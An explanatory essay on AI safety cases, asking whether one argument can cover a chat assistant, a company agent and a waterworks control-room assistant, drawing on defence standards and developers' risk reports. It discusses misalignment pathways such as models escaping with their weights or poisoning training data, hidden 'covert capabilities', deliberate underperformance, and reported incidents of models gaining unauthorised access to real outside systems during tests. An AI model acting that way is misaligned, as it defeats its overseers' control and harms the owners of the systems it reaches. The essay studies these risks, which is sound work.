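# Should one AI safety argument cover very different deployment contexts?

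## What a safety case is and what counts as a different context

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and military suppliers write them, usually to inform a decision such as whether to build something or switch it on. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Until then, safety in many industries had meant following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method's spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that a company could follow the rules without properly assessing its system.

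Since 2024, researchers have been adapting safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A reactor does one job on one site, but the same language model can answer the public in a chat window, work through a company's files and advise the staff of a waterworks. It is not obvious that one argument can cover all these uses.

The usual definition of a safety case comes from Defence Standard 00-56, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007). It describes "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must convince readers, through valid reasoning they can follow, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The standard's definition of "safe" includes the same phrase, so under the 2007 wording a system could be called safe only for a particular use in a particular environment.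 The 2023 edition shortens "a given operating environment" to "a given environment", with no obvious change of meaning.

In ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's nuclear regulator published for its inspectors in June 2026, a claim is an assertion that someone can verify, evidence is the body of facts behind it, and an argument is the reasoning that joins the two. A kettle will do as an example:

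- **Claim:** This kettle is safe enough for boiling water at home.
- **Setting:** A domestic kitchen, mains electricity, nothing in the kettle but water.
- **Argument:** The main danger is fire when the kettle boils dry, and a cut-out switches off the element before it gets hot enough to start one.
- **Evidence:** Testers boiled 1,000 of these kettles dry, and the cut-out worked every time.

If people use the kettle to heat solvents in a laboratory, the test results are still true, but they no longer support the conclusion, because solvent vapour can ignite long before the kettle boils dry. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (1996) warns that after a change of use or operating conditions, engineers cannot directly infer that the system is still tolerably safe, and have to review it.

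A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm in its surroundings, such as a live element with no water over it. Severity is the degree of that harm. A failure rate is how often a defined failure occurs, either as a share of uses or as a number per unit of time. In its 2023 edition, the Ministry of Defence requires contractors to justify the units in which they estimate likelihood. The unit matters because the same rate per use can produce very different rates over time. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 questions, a service that takes ten million questions a day will produce about a hundred dangerous answers daily, while a control room that asks two hundred questions a day will get one every 500 days on average.

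Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The international electrical vocabulary defines tolerable risk as risk that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society" (Electropedia, *tolerable risk*, 2013). The Ministry of Defence's stricter 2007 definition counted a risk above the broadly acceptable level as tolerable only once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Under both definitions, whether a risk is tolerable depends on who bears it and what they get in return, and testing the machinery cannot determine either.

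Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or conditions developers used to train or test a system and those it encounters in use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. A test team may put much less effort into finding them than the public collectively will.

### Three deployments of one model

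Here are three fictional, deliberately ordinary deployments of the same model. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, offers it to the public as a chat assistant. A company connects the model to its records, email and files so that it can carry out tasks there as an agent. A water utility gives it to control-room operators, and it reads the instruments and answers questions. The company and the utility are deployers, organisations that put the model to a particular use. The developer is also the deployer of the chat assistant.

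| | Consumer chat assistant | Company agent | Control-room assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Anyone with a free account, on any subject | About 400 employees | Eight trained operators, two to a shift |
| Tools | Web search | Customer and staff records, email, shared files | Live readings of flow, pressure and chlorine; the plant's manuals |
| Permissions | None outside the conversation | Reads records, sends email in the company's name, changes and deletes files | Reads only; cannot move a valve or alter a dose |
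| Human checks | Nobody sees an answer before the user does; staff look at flagged conversations later | An employee sets the task and can read a log afterwards | An operator decides on every action |
| Worst plausible result of one wrong output | A user takes a fatal dose of a medicine | The agent emails thousands of customers' records to a stranger | An operator cuts the chlorine dose on bad advice, and a town drinks contaminated water |

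In these three cases, a system's permissions do not indicate how severe its worst outcome could be. The control-room assistant cannot operate the plant, but its worst outcome is the most severe of the three because a person with full authority over the plant may act on what it writes.

The same fault can also be trivial in one context and dangerous in another. Suppose the model tends to fill in a missing figure or name with a likely one, without saying so. In the chat window, this mostly means a wrong date for a battle. The company agent guesses a missing email address and sends the records to whoever owns it. In the control room, a chlorine sensor stops reporting and the assistant gives a normal level. The Ministry of Defence notes in its 2023 edition that a normal function, or a failure that contributed to no hazard before, can become hazardous when people use the system in a new environment.

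"System" also needs a careful definition. In 2007 the Ministry of Defence counted personnel and procedures among the possible elements of a system, alongside equipment and software. Clymer and colleagues define an AI "macrosystem" in much the same way, including the models, the ordinary software around them and the people who keep it all safe, such as contractors who review flagged outputs. On this reading, the operator who weighs the assistant's advice is part of what the safety case covers, and the three deployments are three systems that share one very large component. Anyone who wants a single argument for all three has to show that the shared component is enough to establish that they are safe.

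A deployment context is the users, tools, permissions, data, oversight and consequences that surround a model in one kind of use. The ministry's definition of an operating environment is too broad to settle when two contexts count as different, because it includes every external condition acting on a system "at any given moment", and those conditions change constantly. Its working guidance, in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), is more practical. One report may cover several minor variations of a system, with an appendix for each, but a new activity or a change in the system's environment or role calls for a revision.

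The kettle example suggests a rough test: a difference makes a new context when it would make some step of the argument false. Letting the control-room assistant set the chlorine dose itself would certainly do that, because part of the argument relied on the operator making that decision. Translating the chat assistant's menus into Welsh probably wouldn't. By this test, which contexts count as different depends partly on the argument, and an argument that relied on nothing specific to one deployment would have only one context, however many places the model ran in. Much of the disagreement about single and separate arguments is about whether anyone can write such an argument.

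### What "one safety case" can mean

People who ask for one safety case may want one document, one top claim or one body of evidence, and these come apart easily.

The number of documents matters least in deciding whether one safety argument covers several contexts. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) is the international standard for assurance cases, which include safety cases. Under its definitions, a case is distinct from the report that introduces it, and one system can have several cases, perhaps one for the engineers who run a service and another for their regulator. For example, a file titled "Safety case for Model M" might argue in its first chapter that the chat assistant is safe enough for the public, in its second that the agent is safe enough for the company, and in its third that the control-room assistant is safe enough for the waterworks. All three chapters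 draw on the developer's test results in an appendix. The file then contains three top claims and three arguments, which share some of their evidence. Splitting it into three files, each with a copy of the appendix, would not change the reasoning.

Conversely, many documents and several arguments can support a single top claim about a nuclear site. According to ONR, a safety case typically runs to many documents, and an operator with several facilities may write a case for each, plus one for the whole site. The site-wide case integrates the claims of the others and covers whatever the facilities share or depend on.

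For AI deployments, the sense that matters is the top claim, but anyone can produce a single top claim by joining three claims with "and", such as that the model is safe enough in the chat window, and in the company, and in the control room. Formally that is one claim, but the argument for it splits into three branches that take the same work as three separate arguments. A single argument in any interesting sense needs reasoning that is done once and applies to every deployment.

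The same test results can be used to support many claims, but they may not support them all equally well. The kettle tests were good evidence for the claim about the kitchen but nearly useless for the claim about the laboratory.

In 2023 the Ministry of Defence recommended a single safety case "where possible", for reasons of comprehensibility. One case may be easier to follow than several, though it may also grow too big to follow at all. This is a good reason for keeping the material in one document, but it has little bearing on whether an argument about AI in a chat window also applies to AI in a waterworks.

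### How the first frontier AI papers tie the claim to a setting

Two papers from 2024 did much to bring safety cases to frontier AI, and both kept the reference to a setting. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as a rationale that an AI macrosystem is unlikely to cause a catastrophe once its developers deploy it to "a specific setting". The setting is whatever the macrosystem interacts with, including users, online services and physical infrastructure. Developers first describe the system and the setting. Before analysing the model's behaviour, they must also justify their assumptions about the setting, for example that companies allowed to fine-tune the model (train it further) will follow the terms of service. The claim covers only a limited period, the "deployment window", during which the probability of catastrophe must stay below some threshold, such as 0.1%. Extending the window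 requires a new assessment.

Buhl and colleagues define a safety case as an argument that a system is "safe enough in a given operational context", and make scope one of its four components, along with objectives, arguments and evidence. Scope is roughly equivalent to a self-driving car's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the car should work properly. They add in a footnote that the context can be broader than one use case, and they expect it will often be a widespread deployment in which many people use the system in open-ended ways. In their worked sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and a second AI flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The sketch also allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting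 and supporting software, and for some further training. The developer must prepare a new case once the model exceeds those allowances.

So the definition ties the claim to a setting but does not limit how large that setting may be. A developer could name "all deployments of this model" as the operational context and still meet the definition, though that would not guarantee a good argument. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list how to specify the top-level claim and how far arguments and evaluations generalise as open problems.

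Both 2024 papers also cover only catastrophes, which Clymer and colleagues illustrate with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A fatal overdose is far below that scale, and a leak of one company's records probably is too. Only a failure at the waterworks might come close. A safety case limited to catastrophes could therefore cover all three deployments and still leave out the worst harm a wrong output is likely to cause in two of them.

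Supporters of a single argument hold that one safety case can cover every deployment if it rests on facts about the model that stay true wherever it runs. The simplest such fact is that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. Supporters of separate arguments reply that hazards, human checks and tolerable risk depend on where the model is used. Feakins and colleagues take a similar view, holding that safety cases rest on a style of regulation that puts context-specific arguments ahead of fixed standards. A third approach combines a shared core with local parts. The developer argues once about the model and states the assumptions behind that argument, and each deployer has to show that its own setting meets them.

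## The case for one argument covering every deployment

A developer rarely knows everywhere its model will run. In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic, the model's developer, writes that it knows less about other people's use of the model than about its own. It expects the users to include the general public, major governments and other AI developers. A developer in that position can't list every use, so it can start its safety argument from the model, which is the same in all of them, and look for facts about the model that no deployment would change.

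### The inability argument

Clymer and colleagues use the term "inability argument" for the case that a model isn't capable enough to cause a harm. Suppose the harm is a cyberattack that shuts down a water network. Testers give the model the best prompts they can write, the best tools, extra training on similar tasks and plenty of computing time, and it still comes nowhere near succeeding. Someone using the same model through a free chat account has less of all these, so they should fail too.

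This is a bound over contexts. Let s(c) be the highest success rate that anyone could get from the model at the dangerous task in context c. Let t be the success rate below which the harm isn't credible, and let c* be the strongest setting the testers can build. Then:

1. The model stays below the threshold in the strongest setting: s(c*) < t.
2. No deployment gets more out of the model than the strongest setting does: s(c) ≤ s(c*) for every c.
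3. So the model stays below the threshold in every deployment: s(c) < t for every c.

The third line follows from the first two without anyone having to list the contexts. The second line is harder to support because it is a claim about settings the testers have never seen. It holds only if "strongest" is defined broadly.

Capability testing has to include fine-tuning that removes refusals, because a refusal doesn't show that the model is unable to help. Fine-tuning also helps when a model does badly on purpose, but testers need some reason to believe that the training brought out its full ability.

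An argument covering every deployment has to account for repeated attempts. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a test of 100 tries has about a 90% chance of producing no successes. A million tries by the public would produce about 1,000, which is serious if the people trying can tell which attempts worked.

The test setting also has to include whatever a deployment supplies that the laboratory lacks. Settings can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong, though the word "strongest" suggests they can. A test laboratory may have better prompts and more computing time than a waterworks, but the waterworks has live readings, the plant's manuals and an operator who can fill the gaps in a partly correct answer. The developer must either match every deployment on each of these advantages in the test setting or argue that the missing ones wouldn't help.

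Finally, the bound needs a margin for later improvements in prompting and tools. For example, the sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of progress.

Developers have fallen short of this in practice. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risk. In an October 2024 entry, the company admits that some of its tests left out basic techniques, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, though it thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models' abilities was low. It also admits that its methods couldn't confidently predict the safety margin its earlier policy required, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

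A kind of bound that takes less work compares one model with another. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's pre-release tests, Anthropic points out that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, a model it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. It adds that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. This comparison is sensible, but being no more capable "overall" is too weak for a strict bound, because a model can be weaker on average and still be better at the one task that matters.

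An inability argument also stops working when the model improves. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) relied on one for novel chemical and biological weapons. The company judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make them, and the report's summary table listed continued monitoring of the model's capabilities as the only mitigation. By August that judgment had become harder to defend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic now accepts that its models may give such groups significant help. It had meanwhile changed its threshold from AI that can "significantly help" to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, which it judges its models do not meet.

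Developers are also running out of tests that can show what a model is unable to do. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident than before about an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Once a model passes a test, developers can no longer use that test to show that the model can't do something, and they have to build a harder one.

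### The same weights in every deployment

The second argument is about what a model tends to do. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how likely each output is for any given input. The chat assistant, the company agent and the control-room assistant from the previous section all run on the same weights. If the model had hostile aims that it pursued wherever it could, it would have them in all three places. A developer who searches hard for such aims and finds none has therefore learned something about how the model would behave at the waterworks, even without testing it there.

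Anthropic reasons this way in the *Sabotage Risk Report*. It is mainly concerned with "coherent" misaligned goals, meaning harmful aims that a model pursues across a wide range of ordinary interactions. It argues that its training is unlikely to produce such goals, that its tests found no evidence of them, and that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from such tests. Anthropic doesn't think any of these points is enough alone, but together they lead it to conclude that the chance of such goals is very low.

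Breadth matters because testing can miss misbehaviour that has a narrow trigger. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, regardless of topic, testers who read 100,000 conversations have a better than 99.99% chance of seeing at least one case. They also need to recognise it, which is why the argument includes the claim about hiding. But if the model misbehaves only when it reads a certain kind of control-room log, and no tester ever shows it one, reading ten times as many conversations won't help.

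The same weights don't guarantee the same behaviour, because different deployments give the model different inputs. Anthropic acknowledges that its case against context-dependent misalignment, where a model takes on a dangerous goal only in some narrow set of interactions, is "somewhat weaker" because it depends more on exactly which scenarios the company tests. Such misalignment is plausible, since one model from Anthropic's deliberate attempts to produce misalignment behaved badly in some settings but not others.

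The shared-weights argument is strong against faults that appear in every deployment, and a developer needs to make it only once to cover every customer. Its strength against faults that appear in only one kind of deployment depends on whether the tests included that kind.

### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run the models on their own machines, retrain them, remove their safeguards and connect them to whatever they like. These developers can't list every context in which their models will be used, and have no practical way to make users keep to the assumptions of a safety case. Separate arguments would cover only the contexts somebody had thought of, so the decision to publish seems to need a claim about every possible context.

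OpenAI took this approach with its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They trained one version on biology tasks with web browsing and another on hacking competitions. Both versions still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its High capability level in the two fields. The inability argument here relies on tests of fine-tuned versions, which are necessary because anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model.

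The open-weights argument shows that a developer needs a safety argument covering every context, but not that one is available. If the retrained model had been dangerous, rewording the safety case would not have helped, and OpenAI would have had to justify publication on other grounds or withhold the weights. The safety argument is also of little use to a water utility that downloads the model. The utility knows its own plant well, and it can't use a finding that the model can't help build a weapon to decide whether to trust the model's advice on chlorine.

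### Anthropic's company-wide argument

Anthropic's two Risk Reports of 2026 are probably the fullest attempt at a single argument so far. The company doesn't call them safety cases, but they have the parts of one. In the February report, it describes the scope as "Anthropic's activities as a whole", including models that it runs only internally. That is broader than one argument for every deployment of a single model, because it covers many models.

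The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on two models, Claude Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2". Its central definition, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), applies "misalignment" to single computations that a model carries out in some context. A computation is misaligned if it influences the output, or plausibly could, and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model.

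Anthropic then defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from all such computations, after accounting for safeguards. This makes it a single argument, because every conversation in every deployment goes into the same sum. Since harm can't be negative, a low total also means that each deployment's contribution is low.

Nobody can estimate that sum directly, so Anthropic splits it. Misalignment is "known" if the company has reason to think it probably exists. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, appearing across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. Anthropic counts unknown misalignment only if it is "severe", meaning it could contribute to one of eight pathways to catastrophe. These include a model poisoning the training data of future models, escaping with its own weights, and undermining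 decisions in major governments.

For each of the three kinds, the expected harm is a product of three factors. Write P for the probability that the misalignment occurs, H for the expected harm if it does, and U for the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total is then:

(P × H × U for known misalignment) + (P × H × U for unknown pervasive misalignment) + (P × H × U for unknown context-dependent misalignment)

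The numbered claims in the report give reasons for thinking that some factor in each product is small:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability (P) | Harm if it occurs (H) | Share not prevented (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, by definition | Low (Claim 2) | Mitigation "likely" (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | "Very unlikely" (Claim 3) | No claim that it would be small | Mitigation "somewhat likely" (Claim 6) |
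| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low when multiplied by H (Claim 4) | Low when multiplied by P (Claim 4) | Mitigation "likely" (Claim 5) |

Anthropic's argument rests on different grounds for each of the three kinds of misalignment. For known misalignment, it relies on the harm being small. For pervasive misalignment, it relies almost entirely on the misalignment being unlikely, because a fault that went unnoticed everywhere could do great damage and might well get past the safeguards too. For context-dependent misalignment, it relies on expected harm and safeguards together, and according to thezvi, Anthropic is less confident here than about pervasive misalignment.

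Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to misbehave without leaving traces that the company would notice. This is another inability argument, but it has a different use. If the models can't hide misbehavior, a clean record is good evidence that there is little of it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

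Claim 3 has four supports: experience with earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic deliberately designed training to go wrong, a review of the actual training, and an alignment assessment that tests for unwanted aims. Anthropic rates two of these as making unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" and the other two as making it only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can add up to "very unlikely" if they could fail independently. But models good at concealment would show no sign of misalignment in either the experience with earlier models or the alignment assessment, so at least those two supports could fail together.

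Splitting the total risk into three kinds, and each kind into three factors, doesn't by itself show that any of the numbers is small. As thezvi points out, these steps are accounting identities, which hold however large the risk is. He objects more strongly to Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient. A developer that lists eight dangers and prepares for them has learned little about how it would cope with a ninth. This is a serious problem for any single argument, because the more contexts it covers, the more places a ninth danger could come from.

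### Internal and external use

Claim 5.4 is the part of the August argument most directly about deployment. In it, Anthropic holds that catastrophic harm from external use, through known or context-dependent misalignment, is "unlikely compared with internal usage", roughly because there is less external use of the relevant kind and it is more conservative. The claim is trivially true for Model 2, which has no external users. It is also plausible for the eight pathways as a group, since only two of them name organisations outside Anthropic (other large AI developers and major governments).

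The second half of the claim is weaker. Anthropic calls harm from external use only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", whereas for most internal threats it says "likely". Weaker mitigation could make external use riskier than internal use even if its potential for harm is smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without safeguards internal use would cause eight units of harm and external use would cause two. If safeguards miss 10% of the harm from internal use and 50% of the harm from external use, internal use still causes 0.8 units and external use causes 1.

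Anthropic's overall conclusion doesn't require external use to be less risky than internal use, only that both risks be small. But the reasons for thinking each risk is small are different, so the single argument has already split into branches for different contexts, even if there are only two and one covers all of Anthropic's customers.

### How the rating changed

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called this risk very low but not fully negligible, and the February 2026 report gave nearly the same verdict. In June, Anthropic corrected a system card whose summary had rated the alignment risk "low", explaining that the right rating was "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). Seven weeks later, in its August report, the company raised the rating to "low".

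The stated reason for the change was uncertainty. In a later system card, Anthropic attributes it to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic had disclosed three such incidents of its own on 30 July and later found a fourth. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The models ran without the released versions' cyber safeguards, as is standard for such tests.

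Anthropic nevertheless wrote in August that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as The Next Web reports. So the company raised the rating without saying which step of the argument had failed. That may well be honest when events weaken confidence in a whole way of reasoning, but it makes the rating hard to use. If no specific claim has changed, a waterworks can't tell whether the new rating reflects a change in the risk of its own use of the model or only in test environments.

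The words "very low", "low" and "medium" are also hard to compare with anything else. Buhl and colleagues gave their example target as a yearly probability, whereas thezvi doubts that the words have strict definitions, and would himself lean towards "medium". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) conducted an outside review for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

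### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie their arguments more closely to particular deployments. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first assesses whether the model itself reaches a High or Critical level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. If it does, OpenAI must also show that its safeguards are good enough before deploying the model. It must reassess when a change, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, means that its earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

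Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) works similarly. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without mitigations. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before launching the model externally. For the levels that concern AI research, it also reviews large-scale internal deployments.

Both frameworks let one finding cover every deployment as long as the model stays below the threshold. Above it, the developer has to make an argument about safeguards, and may need a new one if it changes how it deploys the model. Neither framework has an equivalent of Anthropic's company-wide total.

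### Everyday harm and uneven safeguards

Like the two 2024 papers, all three companies aim these arguments at extreme outcomes. OpenAI counts harm as severe when it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In February Anthropic gave existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples of "catastrophic risk". By that standard, even the harm to the town that drinks contaminated water would not count.

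Another reason the August argument leaves out the waterworks is that it doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as a control-room assistant filling in a missing chlorine reading with a normal one. In February, Anthropic's description of the sabotage threat included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", but by August, as thezvi notes, the company had explicitly excluded honest mistakes.

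Supporters can fairly reply that Anthropic never offered the reports as a safety case for waterworks, and that it addresses other harms through its usage policy and other research. But the single argument would be hard to extend to those harms. An inability argument relies on the model not being capable enough to cause the harm, so it doesn't cover most everyday harm, which comes from the model's mistakes. Any model can get a chlorine reading wrong, so a safety case needs to show how often that happens and whether anyone catches it, both of which depend on the control room.

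A single argument about catastrophic harm is harder to make once the model has the dangerous capability, because the argument then depends on safeguards, which can differ between deployments. In February, Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse included filters that block dangerous answers, but it exempted some users after vetting them by hand. It later found that the February report had overlooked its human feedback platforms. According to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Fable and Mythos are the same model, with filters added to Fable. A claim about what the weights can do therefore applies to both, but a claim that filters will stop a dangerous request may hold for only one of them.

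A developer can make one argument cover every deployment by assuming the weakest safeguards found in any of them and showing that the risk is still tolerable. In Anthropic's formula, this means using the highest U from any context for all of them. The result holds everywhere, but one poorly protected deployment can make the argument fail for all the well-protected ones, so the developer needs to enforce a minimum standard on every customer. A developer that lets anyone download the weights can't enforce one. It has to set U at 1, as though safeguards prevented nothing, and the argument then depends entirely on what the model can do and how it tends to behave after strangers have retrained it.

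## The case for a separate argument for each context

System-safety engineers, who work on things like aircraft and railway signals, would object to starting from the model. Before examining a component, they ask where it will work, what it will connect to and who could get hurt. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety management in their field always begins by scoping the system and its context and identifying the hazards. On this view, a model by itself has no hazards to analyse, because it can't yet affect anything.

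*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written at the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the fullest statement of this position for AI. Changing an agent's permissions can remove a hazard without changing the model. If the company stops its agent from sending email, the agent can no longer email customers' records to a stranger.

The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* takes the idea to its limit with a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". A wrong answer injures nobody, however capable the model is. Few people would buy a language model this restricted, but the example shows that engineers can remove a danger without knowing anything about the model's goals.

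Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment. In this account, alignment is a kind of requirement, that the system should do what people intend. Safety is about the harm a system can do to others, even when it works exactly as intended. A test for hostile aims would miss the problem if a manager told the company agent to delete all files older than five years and it deleted them all, including accident records that the company has to keep for ten.

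Khlaaf concludes from this that a general-purpose model needs a risk assessment "for each intended use (i.e., per application)". The same risk can have different sources and consequences in different fields. Khlaaf compares this to type certification in aviation, in which a regulator approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. No standard assessment exists for a "generic" vehicle in every domain, and Khlaaf sees no reason why AI should have one.

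The comparison is a good one, but it supports only limited separation. A type certificate covers every aircraft of a given design, whichever airline buys it and wherever it flies. So the analogy counts against one certificate for all vehicles, or one safety case for AI in both a chat window and a waterworks, but it doesn't show that fifty similar waterworks need fifty unrelated arguments.

### One wrong number in three places

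Suppose the model gives a wrong number with complete confidence. The error is the same kind of error in all three deployments, and nearly everything else about it differs:

| | Consumer chat assistant | Company agent | Control-room assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong number | A maximum daily dose twice the real one | A price of £450, emailed to a customer, for an order worth £4,500 | A healthy chlorine level, when the real one is far too low |
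| Consequence | The user takes an overdose | The company loses £4,050 or has an argument with its customer | A town drinks badly disinfected water |
| Who could catch it | The user, by reading the leaflet in the packet | Nobody before the email goes; afterwards, an employee who reads the log | Either operator on the shift, by checking another instrument or taking a sample |
| Severity on Khlaaf's scale | Catastrophic | Major at most | Catastrophic |

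Khlaaf's scale doesn't distinguish the chat assistant from the control room, because its top category includes any death. One poisoned user and a poisoned town both count as catastrophic. Severity alone therefore doesn't determine how accurate the model has to be.

To work that out, let N be the number of relevant figures the model gives in a year, q the chance that nobody catches a wrong one in time, and h the chance that an uncaught error does the harm. Let T be the number of such harms a year that people are prepared to accept. If the model gets a fraction e of its figures wrong, the expected number of harms is e × N × q × h, so the tolerable error rate is:

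e ≤ T / (N × q × h)

With invented but not absurd numbers, the three deployments come out like this:

| | Consumer chat assistant | Company agent | Control-room assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant figures a year (N) | 10,000,000 | 50,000 | 73,000 |
| Chance that nobody catches an error (q) | 1 in 2 | 4 in 5 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that an uncaught error does the harm (h) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 |
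| Acceptable harms a year (T) | 1 | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Tolerable error rate (e) | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 73,000 |

A model that gets one figure in 1,000 wrong would be good enough for the first two deployments, but its error rate would be 73 times too high for the third. If the operators are tired and catch only half of the errors instead of nine in ten, the tolerable error rate in the control room falls to one in 365,000. Testing the model would not reveal this change, because it depends on the operators' shift schedule.

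The developer doesn't choose T alone either. Feakins and colleagues expect the people concerned, such as regulators, users and developers, to decide how much leftover risk they will tolerate. That might take one meeting for the company agent, but at the waterworks the people concerned include the town's residents, who have never heard of the model.

A single argument could require the strictest rate, one in 73,000, in every context. This would be safe, but it would hold a homework helper to the standard required for a water supply. To set that rate, the developer would also have to work out what the waterworks needs, so a single argument would not avoid context-specific analysis.

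The separate approach has its own problem, though, because someone has to estimate these numbers. Khlaaf puts estimating likelihood outside the paper's scope and calls it an open problem, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf also points out that software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause, unlike the random wear of a part. If the assistant invents a reading whenever a particular sensor goes silent, it will be wrong every time an operator asks during that fault, even if it averages only one error in 73,000.

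### "AI safety is not a model property"

In Normal Tech's 2024 *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, people have to specify a context before they can ask a meaningful question about AI safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The text is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email never sees. To be sure that the model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely mainly on defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

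The company agent raises the same difficulty even when no criminal is involved. An email with 3,000 customer records attached is routine if it goes to the company's auditor, but a serious data breach if it goes to a stranger with a similar name. The agent can tell the two apart only if the company has given it a list of who may receive what.

People apply the slogan more broadly than the essay supports. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, and they think their argument applies to many other failures, including accidents, "though less strongly". They exclude overreliance on a flawed model for legal or medical advice, where they say studying models makes sense. They mention an investigation that found high rates of wrong answers about an election in most of the models it tested. So they leave cases like a chatbot giving a wrong dose to people who test models. They also make exceptions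 for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-made child sexual abuse material.

Soon after the essay appeared, Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the deployment, and that blanket statements either way don't help. This seems right, but it concerns where to repair a fault, which can be different from where to look for it. For example, training the model to admit that a reading is missing would help in all three deployments, but the developer would learn how badly that training was needed by looking at the control room.

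Dangerous capability fits the slogan less well. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information about making pathogens was readily available online and that the hard parts were the other steps, such as getting materials and growing cells. Anthropic has since conceded that its models may significantly help with biological weapons. When a model gets better at a dangerous task like this, the danger can rise in every deployment where people can ask for it, and writing a separate argument for each deployment is a slow way to notice the increase.

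### Nimrod XV230

System-safety engineers are wary of arguments from a good record, and in Britain their usual example is the Royal Air Force aircraft Nimrod XV230. On 2 September 2006, it caught fire in mid-air over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), the immediate cause was leaking fuel that met an exposed hot pipe in the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight.

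The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The aircraft already had a safety case, drawn up by its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

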